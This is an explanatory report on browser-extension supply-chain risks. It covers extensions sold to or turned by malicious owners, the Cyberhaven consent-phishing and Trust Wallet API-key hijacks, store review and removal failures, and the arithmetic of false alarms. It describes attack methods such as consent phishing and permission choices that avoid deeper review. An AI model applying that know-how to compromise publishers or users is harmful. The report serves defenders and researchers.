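Dark Mode Google Docs had about 500,000 installations in July 2026, five times as many as PaperPanda. It also changed owners, and an update, version 4.9.68, followed shortly afterwards. Mosajjal compared that version with the previous one in *Dark Mode Google Docs Added Advertising After an Ownership Change*.

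The new version added a banner to the small window that opens when the user clicks the extension's icon. The banner advertised another dark-mode extension. The extension sent the banner's name and the time to a server when the banner appeared, and again if the user clicked it. The parts of the extension that run in the background and inside web pages were byte-for-byte unchanged. Mosajjal found no theft of passwords or browsing data and says that calling it spyware would go too far.

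He linked it to seven smaller extensions that shared code or servers with it, for a total of about 560,000 installations. The eight belonged to seven different store accounts. Since August 2026 Google has allowed new publishers only two extensions each by default. That limit might slow down someone collecting many extensions under one name, but it would have little effect on a buyer already using seven accounts.

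By the time of the July snapshot, Dark Mode Google Docs was no longer in the store. Most users probably came to little harm, though they might reasonably object to the banner, and more so to not knowing that the extension had a new owner. Mosajjal notes that the extension's access to web pages was broad enough for a later version to do much worse. Whether a count of "extensions that turned bad after a sale" includes this case could therefore depend on whether it measures what the owner did or what the owner could have done.

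### Publishers who turn without selling

An extension can also become harmful while its publisher stays the same. The best-known example is a group that the security company Koi named ShadyPanda in December 2025. Koi reported that five of the group's extensions began as legitimate tools. One of them, Clean Master, dated from 2018 or 2019 and had earned Google's Featured badge. In mid-2024, when the five had about 300,000 installations in total, the publisher updated them to check a server every hour for new code to run. Koi's headline figure of 4.3 million installations includes other extensions by the group, mostly for Edge, that collected browsing data.

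No buyer in the table waited anywhere near five years. If ShadyPanda planned this from the beginning, it maintained working software for years to build an audience. It could also have started honestly and changed its mind when the extensions became popular. A long clean record is some evidence in a publisher's favour, since most publishers with one presumably stay honest, but it didn't protect Clean Master's users.

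Some publishers later remove the harmful code. Urban VPN Proxy and two related extensions collected people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. Researchers exposed this on 15 December 2025, and Google removed the extensions from its store. According to Unit 42 research described by The Hacker News, the developer uploaded clean versions in January 2026, probably in response, and all three later returned to the store. Somebody who installs Urban VPN today gets clean code, as far as anyone has reported, but has to trust the publisher who collected the conversations, and who still controls the updates, not to change it again.

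Nguyen's experiment with ModHeader was a far milder case. He kept his account and released code that let an outside company use his users' connections. His users stopped him within days because they could see what had changed and said so in their reviews. Users of the extensions that copied chatbot conversations had much less to notice.

### Buying and building in the same campaign

In August 2026, Socket exposed 19 malicious extensions. The attackers had bought five of them and built the other 14, so the case is useful for comparing the two methods. Socket calls the campaign Superior, after a name in the malicious code.

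The malware arrived over the six months before Socket's report. According to CyberInsider, the extensions kept a connection open to the attackers' servers, which could send new modules at any time. Socket found 16 modules in one extension. Some emptied cryptocurrency wallets or showed fake recovery pages for them. Others stole logged-in sessions from exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance, or copied passwords and email addresses from any website.

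Buying an extension gives an attacker a large audience immediately. The extension that stood out, "Enable Right Click & Copy", had been bought, and it had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge when the malware arrived. An attacker who builds an extension has to attract users first. DomainTools' *Hidden Threats of Dual-Function Malware Found in Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes an unknown actor who had been doing this since about February 2024, using websites that imitated real services, including banks, VPNs and the AI company DeepSeek, to send people to matching extensions in Chrome's store. Socket linked Superior to earlier DomainTools research, probably this paper.

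On the other hand, an attacker who builds an extension doesn't need to find a willing seller, and the store's records never show a change of owner. Public exposure doesn't necessarily end such a campaign. DomainTools' later report, *The AI Frame Campaign Continues*, found that most of the extensions it had tied to one actor were still in Chrome's store after several security companies had written about them.

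The figure of five purchases may be too high. In *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, Zanki (2026) counts 18 extensions for Chrome and one for Edge. "Enable Right Click & Copy" was in both stores, so it may account for two of the 19, in which case the attackers bought four products.

The number of victims is much less certain. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) counts every installation of that one extension as a theft in its headline, but the article says only that 80,000 users were exposed. Many of them will have had no cryptocurrency, and nobody has published a count of emptied wallets. TechSpot adds that both stores eventually removed the extensions, but people who had installed them might still need to delete them by hand.

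### How many sales are harmless

These cases don't show how risky a typical sale is, because researchers picked them for having gone wrong. The table contains nine extensions that turned harmful within about 16 months of each other. Developers could have sold 50 extensions in that time, in which case at least 18% of the sales ended badly, or 5,000, in which case the nine make up less than 0.2%. Google and Microsoft process transfer requests and could count them, but outsiders can only compare old and new versions of store listings.

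Those listings are also an imperfect guide to sales. CB, who asked Google about the Featured badge, wanted to move some extensions to a new account after changing email address. Historical store data would show that as a change of owner, although the same person was in charge. Microsoft gives company reorganisations and project handovers as reasons for a transfer. Conversely, a sale might leave no trace if the seller makes the buyer an admin.

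It can be hard to tell whether an extension was sold or stolen. In February 2025 the software company GitLab identified at least 16 harmful Chrome extensions, with more than 3.2 million users. To those users, the harmful change looked like an ordinary update. AdGuard's *Popular Chrome extensions, including ad blockers, got hijacked* reports that some of the developers had stopped supporting their extensions and lost control of them, while others had probably fallen for fake login pages.

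There must also be harmful extensions that nobody has found. People discovered several of the known cases through luck or the attackers' carelessness. Nano's new owners made users' browsers like hundreds of Instagram posts, ShotBird's new owners left their debugging messages on, and McConnell only looked into The Great Suspender because he was bored. A buyer who quietly copied browsing histories and wrote more careful code might go unnoticed for years.

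The waiting times probably have the same bias. When an extension turns harmful two weeks after a sale, researchers easily connect the two events. If it turns harmful three years later, they may never look up who owned it before, and will then record the case as one where the original publisher turned it harmful. So the true median wait could well be longer than 28 days, and a buyer who has behaved well for a year may still be waiting to turn the extension harmful.

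## Hijacked publisher accounts

Someone who steals a publisher's account usually has to act before the publisher notices, while someone who buys an extension can wait for months. In two well-documented hijacks, of extensions made by Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet, the harmful version was active for at most two and a half days. Both attacks happened at Christmas, when few staff are at work.

### How Cyberhaven lost control of its extension

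Cyberhaven sells software that companies use to track and protect sensitive data. Its Chrome extension had more than 400,000 users, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). On 24 December 2024, Cyberhaven received an email at the support address in the extension's public store listing. The email claimed that the extension violated Google's policies and might be removed from the store, The Record's *Hackers target dozens of VPN and AI extensions for Google Chrome* reports. LayerX (2024) found a post by another developer who had received such an email the day before.

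A publisher has good reason to open a message like this. Google's *Best practices for extension developers* recommends that a person read all mail from the store, so that the publisher doesn't miss a takedown warning.

The link led a Cyberhaven employee to a page on Google's own website, where he agreed to give an app called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to his account. The page was part of OAuth, which lets people authorise an app to act for them without telling it their password. Google then issued the app a token, a string of characters that allowed its holder to upload and publish extensions. Security researchers call this trick consent phishing.

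The employee used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and was enrolled in Google's Advanced Protection. According to Cyberhaven (2024), he never received a prompt for the second proof, and the attacker never obtained his password. He was probably already logged in, so he didn't have to prove his identity again. A physical security key would not have helped either, because it blocks logins on imitation websites and this page was genuine.

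The request itself was not unusual either. In *Guide to secure browser extension deployment*, Louw (2025) notes that developers who automate their Chrome releases authorise an app of their own in exactly the same way. Google marks some apps as "verified", but its *API Reference* warns that Google may withhold this status from any app that can write to the store, and that unverified apps still work. A developer's own tool and an attacker's app could therefore both be unverified.

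### Twenty-five hours at Christmas

The attacker copied a clean version of the extension, altered its background script and added a content script. The store reviewed the result and approved it as version 24.10.4.

The background script downloaded a settings file that specified which website to target. On the computers Cyberhaven examined, the target was always Facebook. When a logged-in user visited the site, the extension collected their Facebook access token and details of their business and advertising accounts, and sent these to the attacker along with their cookies. It also searched the page for a certain kind of QR code whenever the user clicked. Cyberhaven believes this was meant to get around Facebook's second login check.

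The harmful code was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December until 2:50 a.m. the next day, according to *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024). Ting, the company's chief executive, writes that its security team detected the compromise at 11:54 p.m. on the 25th, more than 22 hours after it began, and removed the package within an hour. Cyberhaven doesn't explain in its public posts how the team noticed. The company then published a clean version, 24.10.5, and notified affected customers at 10:09 a.m. on the 26th. Some customers later complained that the message had gone to spam or to the wrong person.

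Cyberhaven has not disclosed how many browsers received the harmful version, but Chrome's update-check interval allows a rough estimate. A browser already open at 1:32 would have checked by 7:32, and one opened later would have checked when it started, so nearly every browser in use during those 25 hours would have fetched the new version. The number in use is harder to estimate because Cyberhaven's customers are companies and most of the period fell on Christmas Day. If a tenth of the 400,000 users had their browsers open, about 40,000 fetched it, and if half did, about 200,000. On an ordinary workday, almost all 400,000 could have fetched it.

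Quicker detection would have made a large difference, because only about a fifth of running browsers fetch an update in its first hour. Browsers that had fetched 24.10.4 kept it until they next checked for updates. The security executive Or Eshed told The Hacker News (2024) that an installed copy can keep sending data after the store has removed the extension.

Users who received the version could lose data only if they also visited Facebook while logged in. The extension left one trace in the browser's storage when it downloaded its settings and another when it had probably sent data, so customers could check which computers had lost data.

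### The wider campaign

The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Chrome Extension Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports at least 36 compromised extensions with about 2.6 million users in total. Most were AI tools or VPNs, according to The Record.

Some of these extensions may not have been hijacked. SecurityWeek's *Cyberhaven Chrome Extension Hack Linked to Widening Supply Chain Campaign* describes Tuckner's earlier list of 29, of which three dated from 2023, ten from earlier in 2024 and 16 from December 2024. Tuckner and Wladimir Palant, the founder of the ad blocker Adblock Plus, then found that some developers had added the data-gathering code themselves, as part of a software kit for earning money from their extensions. Those cases are more like Nguyen's deal with Infatica than the Cyberhaven hack.

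The 2.6 million figure is the number of users exposed, as is the 80,000 figure for the Superior campaign. However, heise online's *Login data and chatGPT keys targeted* reports that the attack compromised the personal data of 2.6 million people.

The attackers had prepared well beyond Cyberhaven. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) found 18 domain names pointing to one of the servers used in the attack, most of them set up in the last week of December. Many imitated product names. A settings file from one that imitated Internxt VPN targeted ChatGPT instead of Facebook. DomainTools considers the attackers more likely to be criminals than a government. Its list of related domains also includes one called "extensionbuysell", so the attackers may have been interested in buying extensions as well as stealing them, though the name alone is weak evidence.

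### Trust Wallet

Trust Wallet makes software for holding cryptocurrency. On 24 December 2025, someone published a harmful version of its Chrome extension, version 2.68, without the company's approval.

Trust Wallet traces the theft to an attack called Sha1-Hulud, which spread in November 2025 through npm, a public library of code that many developers build on. The attack exposed secrets that Trust Wallet's developers kept on GitHub. These gave the thief the extension's source code and a key to the Chrome Web Store's API, which lets programs upload and publish extensions without anyone opening the dashboard. The company has "high confidence" that this was the likely cause, but it was still investigating when it published this account.

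The thief registered a web address resembling one of Trust Wallet's own, altered an earlier version of the real source code so that it sent wallet data there, and used the stolen key to upload the result as version 2.68. Trust Wallet's timeline shows that this version passed Google's store review and then went out automatically. When the company says the version was published "without mandatory review", it is referring to its own review, which the thief avoided.

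Thieves stole about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallets. Only people who logged in to the extension during the affected period were at risk. Trust Wallet promised to reimburse victims and soon had more than 5,000 claims, about twice the number of wallets it had identified. Many of the claims were therefore probably duplicates or fraudulent.

Outside investigators publicly reported the first thefts on 25 December, while Trust Wallet's internal systems and its partner Hashdit were also raising alerts. Some researchers flooded the thief's server with traffic to try to knock it offline. Trust Wallet re-released its last clean version under a higher number, 2.69. It warned the public only once that version was available, so that users could update safely. But the theft depended on users logging in, so an earlier warning to leave the extension closed might have saved some of them money.

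The stolen key still worked on 24 December, at least three weeks after it leaked. Publishing credentials can last a long time by design. Google's *Use the Chrome Web Store Publish API* describes an access token that expires after an hour and a refresh token that can obtain new ones. In a tutorial by CircleCI (2025), a company that automates software releases, developers store the refresh token so that they don't need to log in again. Trust Wallet doesn't specify which type of credential it lost.

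### Why the weakest secret decides

Cyberhaven's attacker used a consent token and Trust Wallet's attacker used an API key, so neither theft required a password. In each case, that one credential was enough to reach every user.

Most companies that publish extensions have several such secrets. Each person on the store account has a login and may have authorised apps. The build system, which turns source code into a finished package, may hold an API key. Administrators can reset other people's accounts or change the build system's rules. Louw, who co-founded the browser-security company Push, mapped these routes and found that most run through a single person or computer.

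Suppose a publisher has n secrets that each allow a release, and pᵢ is the chance that an attacker obtains secret i in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance of a hijack is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A publisher can spend a lot on protecting logins and still be easy to hijack if it stores an API key carelessly. Suppose it has four logins, each with a 1% chance of being stolen, and an API key with a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen is 8.7%. Making one login impossible to steal reduces that only to 7.8%, while storing the API key as safely as the logins reduces it to 4.9%. These numbers are invented, and real risks aren't independent, since one infected laptop can expose several secrets at once.

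The secrets also tend to give more access than necessary. GitLab's *Browser Extensions*, a page in its staff handbook, describes a shared publisher account through which every member of a group can publish. In October 2025 Google began allowing service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person, to publish extensions. A developer asked how to keep the credentials for a test extension separate from those for the real one. Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team replied that a service account gets access to everything the publisher owns, and that narrower access was not on the roadmap.

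### Verified uploads

After the attack, Cyberhaven complained in its *Final analysis* (2025) that the Chrome store didn't let it sign its own extension. Four months later Google introduced verified uploads, which roughly allow this. The publisher gives the store a public key, and the store rejects any later package not signed with the matching private key.

This would probably have stopped the attack on Cyberhaven, because the attacker's token allowed uploading but would not have produced a valid signature. The feature was more than seven months old by Christmas 2025, so Trust Wallet could have used it too, but the company's account of the attack doesn't mention it. It might not have helped if developers had stored the private key on GitHub beside the API key, because the thief could have taken both. Storing them together is tempting when releases are automated, because the build system needs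 to sign every version. Google's scheme also relies on one key, so whoever holds it can sign alone.

### Roles, approval and access

*Empower your team with expanded roles in the Developer Dashboard* (Bay, 2026) describes the four roles that the Chrome store has offered members of a publisher account since April 2026. An analyst can now be made a Viewer, who can read statistics but not change anything, so an attacker who phishes that analyst doesn't gain the power to publish. But an Item manager, the next role up, can upload and publish a new version alone. Google also converted existing Members into Editors, who can do the same, so old accounts are no safer until an administrator reduces someone's role.

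In January 2025, Louw had asked for a stronger safeguard that would let one person upload a version and require another to publish it. None of the main stores offered this then, and Google's current table of permissions doesn't include it.

Publishers can set up two-person approval themselves. In Louw's design, developers submit changes to a protected copy of the source code and never upload to the store themselves. A second developer has to approve each change, and the build system then publishes the result automatically. An attacker would have to compromise two people before either raised the alarm. Louw thinks this is much more than twice as hard as compromising one, especially in a small team.

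But Trust Wallet already required internal approval for its releases, and the attacker bypassed it with the stolen API key. Approval protects a publisher only if nobody can publish without it. Louw therefore recommends keeping the API key where developers can't read it and preventing them from changing the approval rules.

He also recommends that developers have no everyday access to the store. For rare tasks such as changing a description, they would use a separate account that stays disabled until needed, requires a physical key and can't authorise outside apps. Cyberhaven adopted much of this after the attack. It replaced several senior developers' permanent access to the store with an emergency account managed by its security team. It also stopped employees from authorising apps without that team's review, which would have blocked the "Privacy Policy Extension" trick.

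Automation concentrates risk in the build system. Louw replies that publishers depend on that system anyway, because any code slipped into it will be released. This is only partly convincing, because the Trust Wallet thief didn't have to slip code past anyone. The leaked key let the thief upload directly to the store, and a company that uploads by hand has no such key to leak. However, its employees can still be tricked into giving up their logins or granting access to the account, and people are hard to protect from a well-timed email. Automated publishing is probably still the better choice for a company that can store its key securely.

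A simpler measure is an automatic alert when the store lists a version that the publisher's build system didn't produce. Both hijacks would have triggered it, and Cyberhaven might have learned of the problem 22 hours sooner. Google's *Introducing a new Chrome Web Store API* (2025) describes functions that would allow an even earlier response, since a publisher's software can now look up a version awaiting review and cancel it. The API now also supports delayed release, but a hijacker can choose immediate release.

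### Who uses these protections

There is little public evidence of how many publishers use verified uploads, which are optional. Neither Google's announcement nor its 2026 summary of extension news, *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026), gives a figure. In September 2025 an early adopter reported in *Uploading CRX via Chrome Web Store API* (Jebibot, 2025) that the API had rejected a signed package. A reply in the thread explained that the API required two headers missing from the documentation.

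Louw also asked stores to show which extensions require two people to approve a release, so that users could take this into account. Business customers can ask a supplier how it protects its releases, but someone installing a free extension usually can't. A developer who works alone has nobody to give a second approval, but can still use verified uploads if they know about them and keep the key safe. Mihajlija reports that monthly registrations of new extension developers more than doubled in a year, so there are many more accounts to protect.

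## What store review catches and what it misses

Google's store approved the hijacked versions of the Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet extensions and distributed the harmful updates that buyers wrote for QuickLens and PaperPanda. These cases show that review can fail, but not how often it fails or how long harmful extensions usually stay in the store. Several research teams outside Google have tried to measure both by collecting data on hundreds of thousands of extensions, including many that Google later removed.

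### What reviewers look at

The automated part of Google's review uses machine learning, according to AdGuard's *Google is failing miserably at weeding out bad extensions, new research indicates*. Google says little about what prompts its staff to look more closely. In April 2026 Benz advised developers that requesting fewer permissions can speed up review, and Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team said in the same discussion that some submissions need more in-depth review than others. Dunk also said Google doesn't show developers their place in the queue because even that could tell bad actors how long Google is spending on their extension and how the system works.

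Some malicious developers may list individual addresses in their permission requests to avoid the in-depth review that a request for access to every site brings. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) suggests this explanation after comparing the permissions of harmful and apparently harmless extensions. The apparently harmless ones often asked for access to every site. Malicious ones more often listed individual addresses, many of them Google's, and a quarter listed 198 or more. But 1,130 of the extensions in the data listed Google addresses in the same way, so a few prolific developers could account for much of the pattern.

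Some abuse needs very little access. In October 2026, *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) identified 319 extensions, with 13.4 million users, that hijacked searches and earned referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. Many posed as PDF or search tools. They sent each search through the operators' servers, so the operators could see what people were looking for (Arntz, 2026, *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users*). Some required no dangerous permissions and did not appear in the store's own search results (Antipov, 2026, *319 расширений Chrome перехватывают ваши поисковые запросы*). A reviewer who concentrates on extensions with broad permissions would probably check these last. Hijacking searches does less harm than stealing passwords, though searches can reveal an illness or a debt.

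Nearly all the measurements concern Chrome, because neither Microsoft nor Mozilla publishes its reasons for removing extensions. A developer in the April discussion wrote that Edge's reviews used to take a week or more but had become faster than Chrome's. Chaudhry and colleagues saw large numbers of extensions disappear from Edge on single days, which suggests that Microsoft automates some enforcement. Mozilla validates Firefox extensions automatically before release, and its staff may not read the code until afterwards.

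Neither of the other stores appears to be immune. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes a group of extensions in all three stores, some of which had been active since 2020. They used steganography, which means hiding data inside an innocent-looking file such as an image. A scanner that reads only the program code would miss data hidden this way.

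### What removal does to installed copies

Removing an extension from the store prevents new installations, but what happens to existing copies depends on why Google removed it. Google labels the extensions it takes down as malware, policy violations or minor policy violations. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) reports that since version 117, Chrome has used these labels to disable malware in users' browsers and to show warnings on its extensions page. An extension removed only for breaking a policy may therefore still be running in the browsers of people who installed it.

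The labels therefore need to be accurate, but they appear to be inconsistent. Moreno and colleagues examined about 2,500 nearly identical extensions that put a wallpaper on the browser's new-tab page. Google had removed them all, labelling 822 as malware, 829 as policy violations and 899 as minor violations. The researchers inspected a random sample and found no meaningful difference in behaviour. Under the current system, labels like these would result in one extension being disabled while a nearly identical one kept running.

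Google also changes the labels on some extensions after removing them. Chaudhry and colleagues describe an extension for unblocking the Chinese video site Youku that Google removed from its store in July 2024 without giving a reason. In March 2025 Google labeled it malware, although the extension had not changed since its removal. If Chrome waited for that label before disabling installed copies, users ran the extension for eight months longer than necessary.

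The same researchers found 104 extensions that returned to Chrome's store after removal for malware, contradicting earlier reports that such removals were permanent. Some of these readmissions may have been justified. A developer can take out the harmful code and resubmit, as the makers of Urban VPN Proxy did, and an honest publisher who has recovered a hijacked account needs a way back. Google may also have removed some of the extensions in error. But the removal reason changed for 21 of the 104 even though they were removed only once, so the record doesn't always show what Google thought was wrong.

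### How long harmful extensions stay

Hsu and colleagues used ChromeStats, which has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020, to identify 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between then and May 2023. These extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. The longest-lived, TeleApp, was last updated in December 2013 and stayed until June 2022.

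Hsu and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, because an extension might already have been harmful before its last update. That is true of ordinary malware, but a publisher can also make an extension harmful after its last update by changing the settings the extension fetches from a server. In that case, the time since the update overstates how long users were in danger.

Moreno and colleagues reached a broadly similar result with their own data. They visited the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions in about 900,000 versions. Half of the malware lasted more than 282 days from the release of the offending version to its removal. The median for policy violations was 743 days. Of everything it took down, Google removed only 4% within a week and 13% within a month.

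Hsu and colleagues estimated how many people this affected by adding up the users each malicious extension had when Google removed it. The total was 280 million over almost three years. This counts someone with three malicious extensions three times, so the number of people affected is lower. Malicious extensions averaged 27,000 users each, but three quarters of them had about 5,000 or fewer.

One group of about 1,200 new-tab extensions in Moreno's data had a combined 154 million users, although the group lasted only about two months. The extensions may have spread very fast, or somebody may have inflated the counts. Google labelled nearly all of them as minor violations, so they have little effect on the malware total, but their numbers are a good reason to treat all of these user totals with caution.

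User ratings provide little warning. About half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for harmless ones.

### Copies of removed extensions

Store staff could save work by comparing new submissions with extensions they have already removed. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools with identical background scripts. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, and none of the three had changed between those dates. The researchers concluded that Google was probably not checking for similar code.

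Moreno and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. Their software listed what each extension declared in its manifest and which browser functions it called, both by reading the code and by running it in a simulated browser. It turned each list into text, used a language model to convert the text into a string of numbers, and grouped extensions whose numbers were close together. It correctly judged whether two extensions were similar in 83% of 220 test pairs.

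The researchers then looked at every group in which Google had taken down at least one extension. Google had removed 72% of the 100,957 extensions in these groups, and developers had withdrawn 11%. The other 17%, or 17,021 extensions, were still in the store. Across all these groups, 86% of the extensions were identical or very similar to an earlier one that Google had taken down.

Most of this is junk rather than theft. New-tab wallpapers made up 83% of the extensions in the 65 largest groups, and Google did not ban sets of highly similar extensions until June 2021. The figure of 17,021 is also probably too high, because a single removal made a whole group suspect. One group consisted of 878 apps for public display screens, made by 612 publishers with a tool that Google provided. Each app did little except open a web address, so the software grouped them together. Of these apps, 717 were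 still in the store, and many are presumably harmless.

Lapses involving repeat offenders are harder to excuse, because Google's policy is to suspend accounts for repeated violations. Moreno and colleagues counted 6,156 publishers that had more than one extension taken down by Google, and 663 of them still had at least one suspect extension in the store.

### What antivirus software adds

VirusTotal runs files through dozens of antivirus engines. Moreno and colleagues looked up 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware, and only 83 of them, about 1%, had been flagged by any engine. The share is this low largely because 95% of the extensions weren't in VirusTotal's collection, so its engines had never scanned them. Engines flagged about 31% of the 270 that were in the collection.

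Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, submitted 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal. At least one antivirus engine flagged 293 of them (4%), and two or more engines flagged only 173. The engines missed most of the malicious extensions even when they had the files, so a company that relies on antivirus software to check its employees' extensions has little protection.

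### Why a detector with 98% accuracy missed newer malware

Rosenzweig and colleagues mainly wanted to build a better way to detect malicious extensions. They combined those 7,140 malicious extensions with 63,598 that they assumed were harmless because they had last been updated before 2023 and were still in the store in November 2023. They trained a program on a random 80% of the combined set, using the structure of each extension's code and facts such as its permissions, number of files and reviews. When tested on the remaining 20%, the program classified 98% correctly.

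The researchers then ran three versions of the detector on 35,462 extensions published or updated in 2023. All three versions flagged 1,131 as malicious. Google had already removed 28 of these when the researchers checked. They examined another 200 by hand, confirmed 40 as malicious and found 12 more suspicious. The exercise was useful, since the 68 confirmed extensions together had more than 13 million users, but most of the alarms they checked were probably false.

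The random split had made the task too easy because the training set included malware from every year, including 2023. When the researchers used the 2023 malware only for testing, the detectors missed 54% to 79% of it, though they still missed only 4% to 6% of the older malware. The version that looked only at code did worst, perhaps because attackers disguised their code but left other clues in place.

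Researchers call this concept drift, meaning that what a program has learned to recognise changes over time. The clues the detector relied on suggest how it happened here. The most useful was the number of files, with a median of 141 in malicious extensions and 16 in harmless ones. Words such as "wallpaper" and "tab" in the description also helped, as did the number of extensions by the same developer. These clues help identify mass-produced wallpaper extensions but are of little use against a buyer who adds ten lines of code to an established tool. The detector's results worsened sharply in 2021 and 2022, perhaps partly because Google began to ban sets of near-identical extensions around that time.

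Retraining helps only after somebody has identified the new malware, and that can take most of a year.

### Extensions that Chrome removed and Edge kept

Many developers publish the same extension for Chrome and Edge. When Google finds malware in the Chrome version, Microsoft could check the Edge version straight away. Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether this happens, using 6,000 pairs that ChromeStats had matched by name, developer and description. In 79 of these pairs, Google had removed the Chrome extension for malware. The researchers compared the code of different versions, then read the closest matches and ran them.

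They confirmed malware in 13 Edge extensions that Microsoft had not removed when Google acted. Eleven were still available when the study period ended in March 2025, with almost 134,000 users. On average, 551 days had passed since Google removed their Chrome counterparts. (Counting all 13, the average was 480 days.)

One of the 13 was a screen recorder that advertised itself to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it collected the browser's cookies, picked out those from Facebook and sent them to an outside server. Google removed the Chrome version in August 2024. Soon afterwards, the Edge version received two updates containing the same cookie-stealing code, so Microsoft had two more chances to catch it.

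The researchers reported seven extensions to Microsoft on 16 December 2025, and within a day it had confirmed and removed five. It doesn't seem to have found them difficult to judge, so they had apparently stayed in the store because it hadn't looked at them again. A shared list of removals would be an easy improvement, though some malicious developers would avoid it by using different names in each store. Those in the study already varied their developer names more than others did, so the researchers probably missed some pairs.

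### Google's figures

Google gives a much more favourable account. Its Chrome security team wrote in June 2024 that less than 1% of all installations from the store that year had been found to include malware. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, a 2015 study by Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues at Google, reports that Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10% of everything submitted, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. The study puts the system's detection rate at 96.5%.

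These numbers can be consistent with the outside research. If criminals submitted 1,000 malicious extensions, and Google stopped 950 within an hour but took a year to find the other 50, Google could correctly say that it catches 95% almost immediately. A researcher who saw only what reached the store could also correctly report finding 50 malicious extensions that lasted a year on average. Both ChromeStats and Moreno's team checked the store once a day, so they could easily miss an extension that survived for 25 minutes.

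The 1% figure covers only malware that Google had found by June. If half of all malicious extensions last more than 282 days, as in Moreno's data, most of those released in January 2024 would still have been undiscovered then. Even 1% of extension users is more than 16 million, because Hsu and colleagues put the total at more than 1.6 billion, again counting people once for each extension they have.

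### Why nobody outside Google knows the detection rate

Outsiders can't calculate the detection rate, the share of harmful submissions that review stops, because Google doesn't publish the number it blocks and they can't count the harmful extensions that nobody has found. Jagpal and colleagues could see the blocked submissions, but they still had to measure their system against malware that Google eventually recognised. Their study is also more than ten years old.

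The outside studies also depend on Google's labels. Hsu and colleagues and Moreno and colleagues counted an extension as malware if Google said it was. Malware that Google never noticed was therefore counted as harmless, which made review look better than it was. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained their detector on the same labels, so it was trained to reproduce Google's past decisions, including any oversights.

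Store review may also label harmless extensions as malware. Moreno's team inspected 90 popular extensions that Google had labelled as malware and that VirusTotal didn't have, and couldn't see why Google had labelled 29 of them. Google may have been wrong about those, or it may have had evidence that outsiders lacked, such as what an extension's server had been sending to users.

If Google let outside experts audit a random sample of a few thousand recently approved updates, they could produce a better estimate of how many harmful ones get through. The sample would need to be large because harmful updates are probably rare, and the experts would miss some as well.

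### Why most alarms are false

Harmful updates are so rare that review is difficult even with a good detector. In an invented example, publishers submit 100,000 updates, of which 100 are harmful. An automated check catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
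| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The check misses 10 harmful updates and raises 999 false alarms for 90 true ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. In general, if p is the share of updates that are harmful, d the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of harmless updates that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, the false-alarm rate f matters most. Reducing f from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, and almost half of all alarms would be real. But a stricter threshold for raising an alarm usually catches fewer harmful updates.

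The check in this example is still worth having, because it reduces the share of harmful updates from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900 among those it passes. But someone has to review the 1,089 alarms, which would take about 545 hours at half an hour each. A reviewer who has just cleared ten harmless updates in a row may also check the next one less carefully.

Chrome's store received 200 to 600 updates a day in the period Hsu and colleagues studied, so 100,000 updates would have taken five to 17 months to arrive. The detection rates are also plausible. In its first test, the best detector from Rosenzweig and colleagues caught 95% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless extensions. If one update in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of the updates it flagged would be harmful. If it caught only 34% of malware, as it did with the 2023 extensions, that share would be below 3%.

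The same arithmetic makes a change of ownership less useful as a warning sign. Chaudhry and colleagues found that 20% of malicious Chrome extensions had changed their developer's name at some point, compared with 11% of the rest. Investigating every such change would have meant checking 23,033 extensions, of which only 235, or 1%, were malware, and would still have missed four fifths of the malware. A new developer name doesn't always mean a sale, but stores that check every sale can expect to find mostly honest buyers. Marketplaces that scan skills for AI agents face the same difficulty.

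### The backlog of 2026

False alarms and slow reviews both harm honest publishers, and the delays in April 2026 showed how serious that harm can be. Google blamed the delays on a surge in submissions, which developers suspected was due to AI coding tools that let almost anyone produce an extension. Dunk later said that submissions were rising from all kinds of developers, not only newcomers.

In the discussion below Benz's notice, developers complained of waits of up to 28 days for simple fixes. One developer, with more than 200,000 new installations a month, expected to wait that long to fix a bug affecting all his new users, but later reported that review had taken seven days. An extension submitted on 11 April was still in review on 6 May. Another developer got quick approval for feature updates but waited days for approval of a fix to an extension that no longer worked at all.

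The makers of Inssist, an Instagram tool with 600,000 users, needed to release a fix for an incompatibility with a recent browser change. After two weeks, Google rejected it, saying the listing described the product as free when it wasn't. The company replied that the reviewer had added the word "free" to the sentence he quoted, although another developer pointed out that the word did appear elsewhere in the listing. Inssist estimated its loss at 12% of its subscription revenue.

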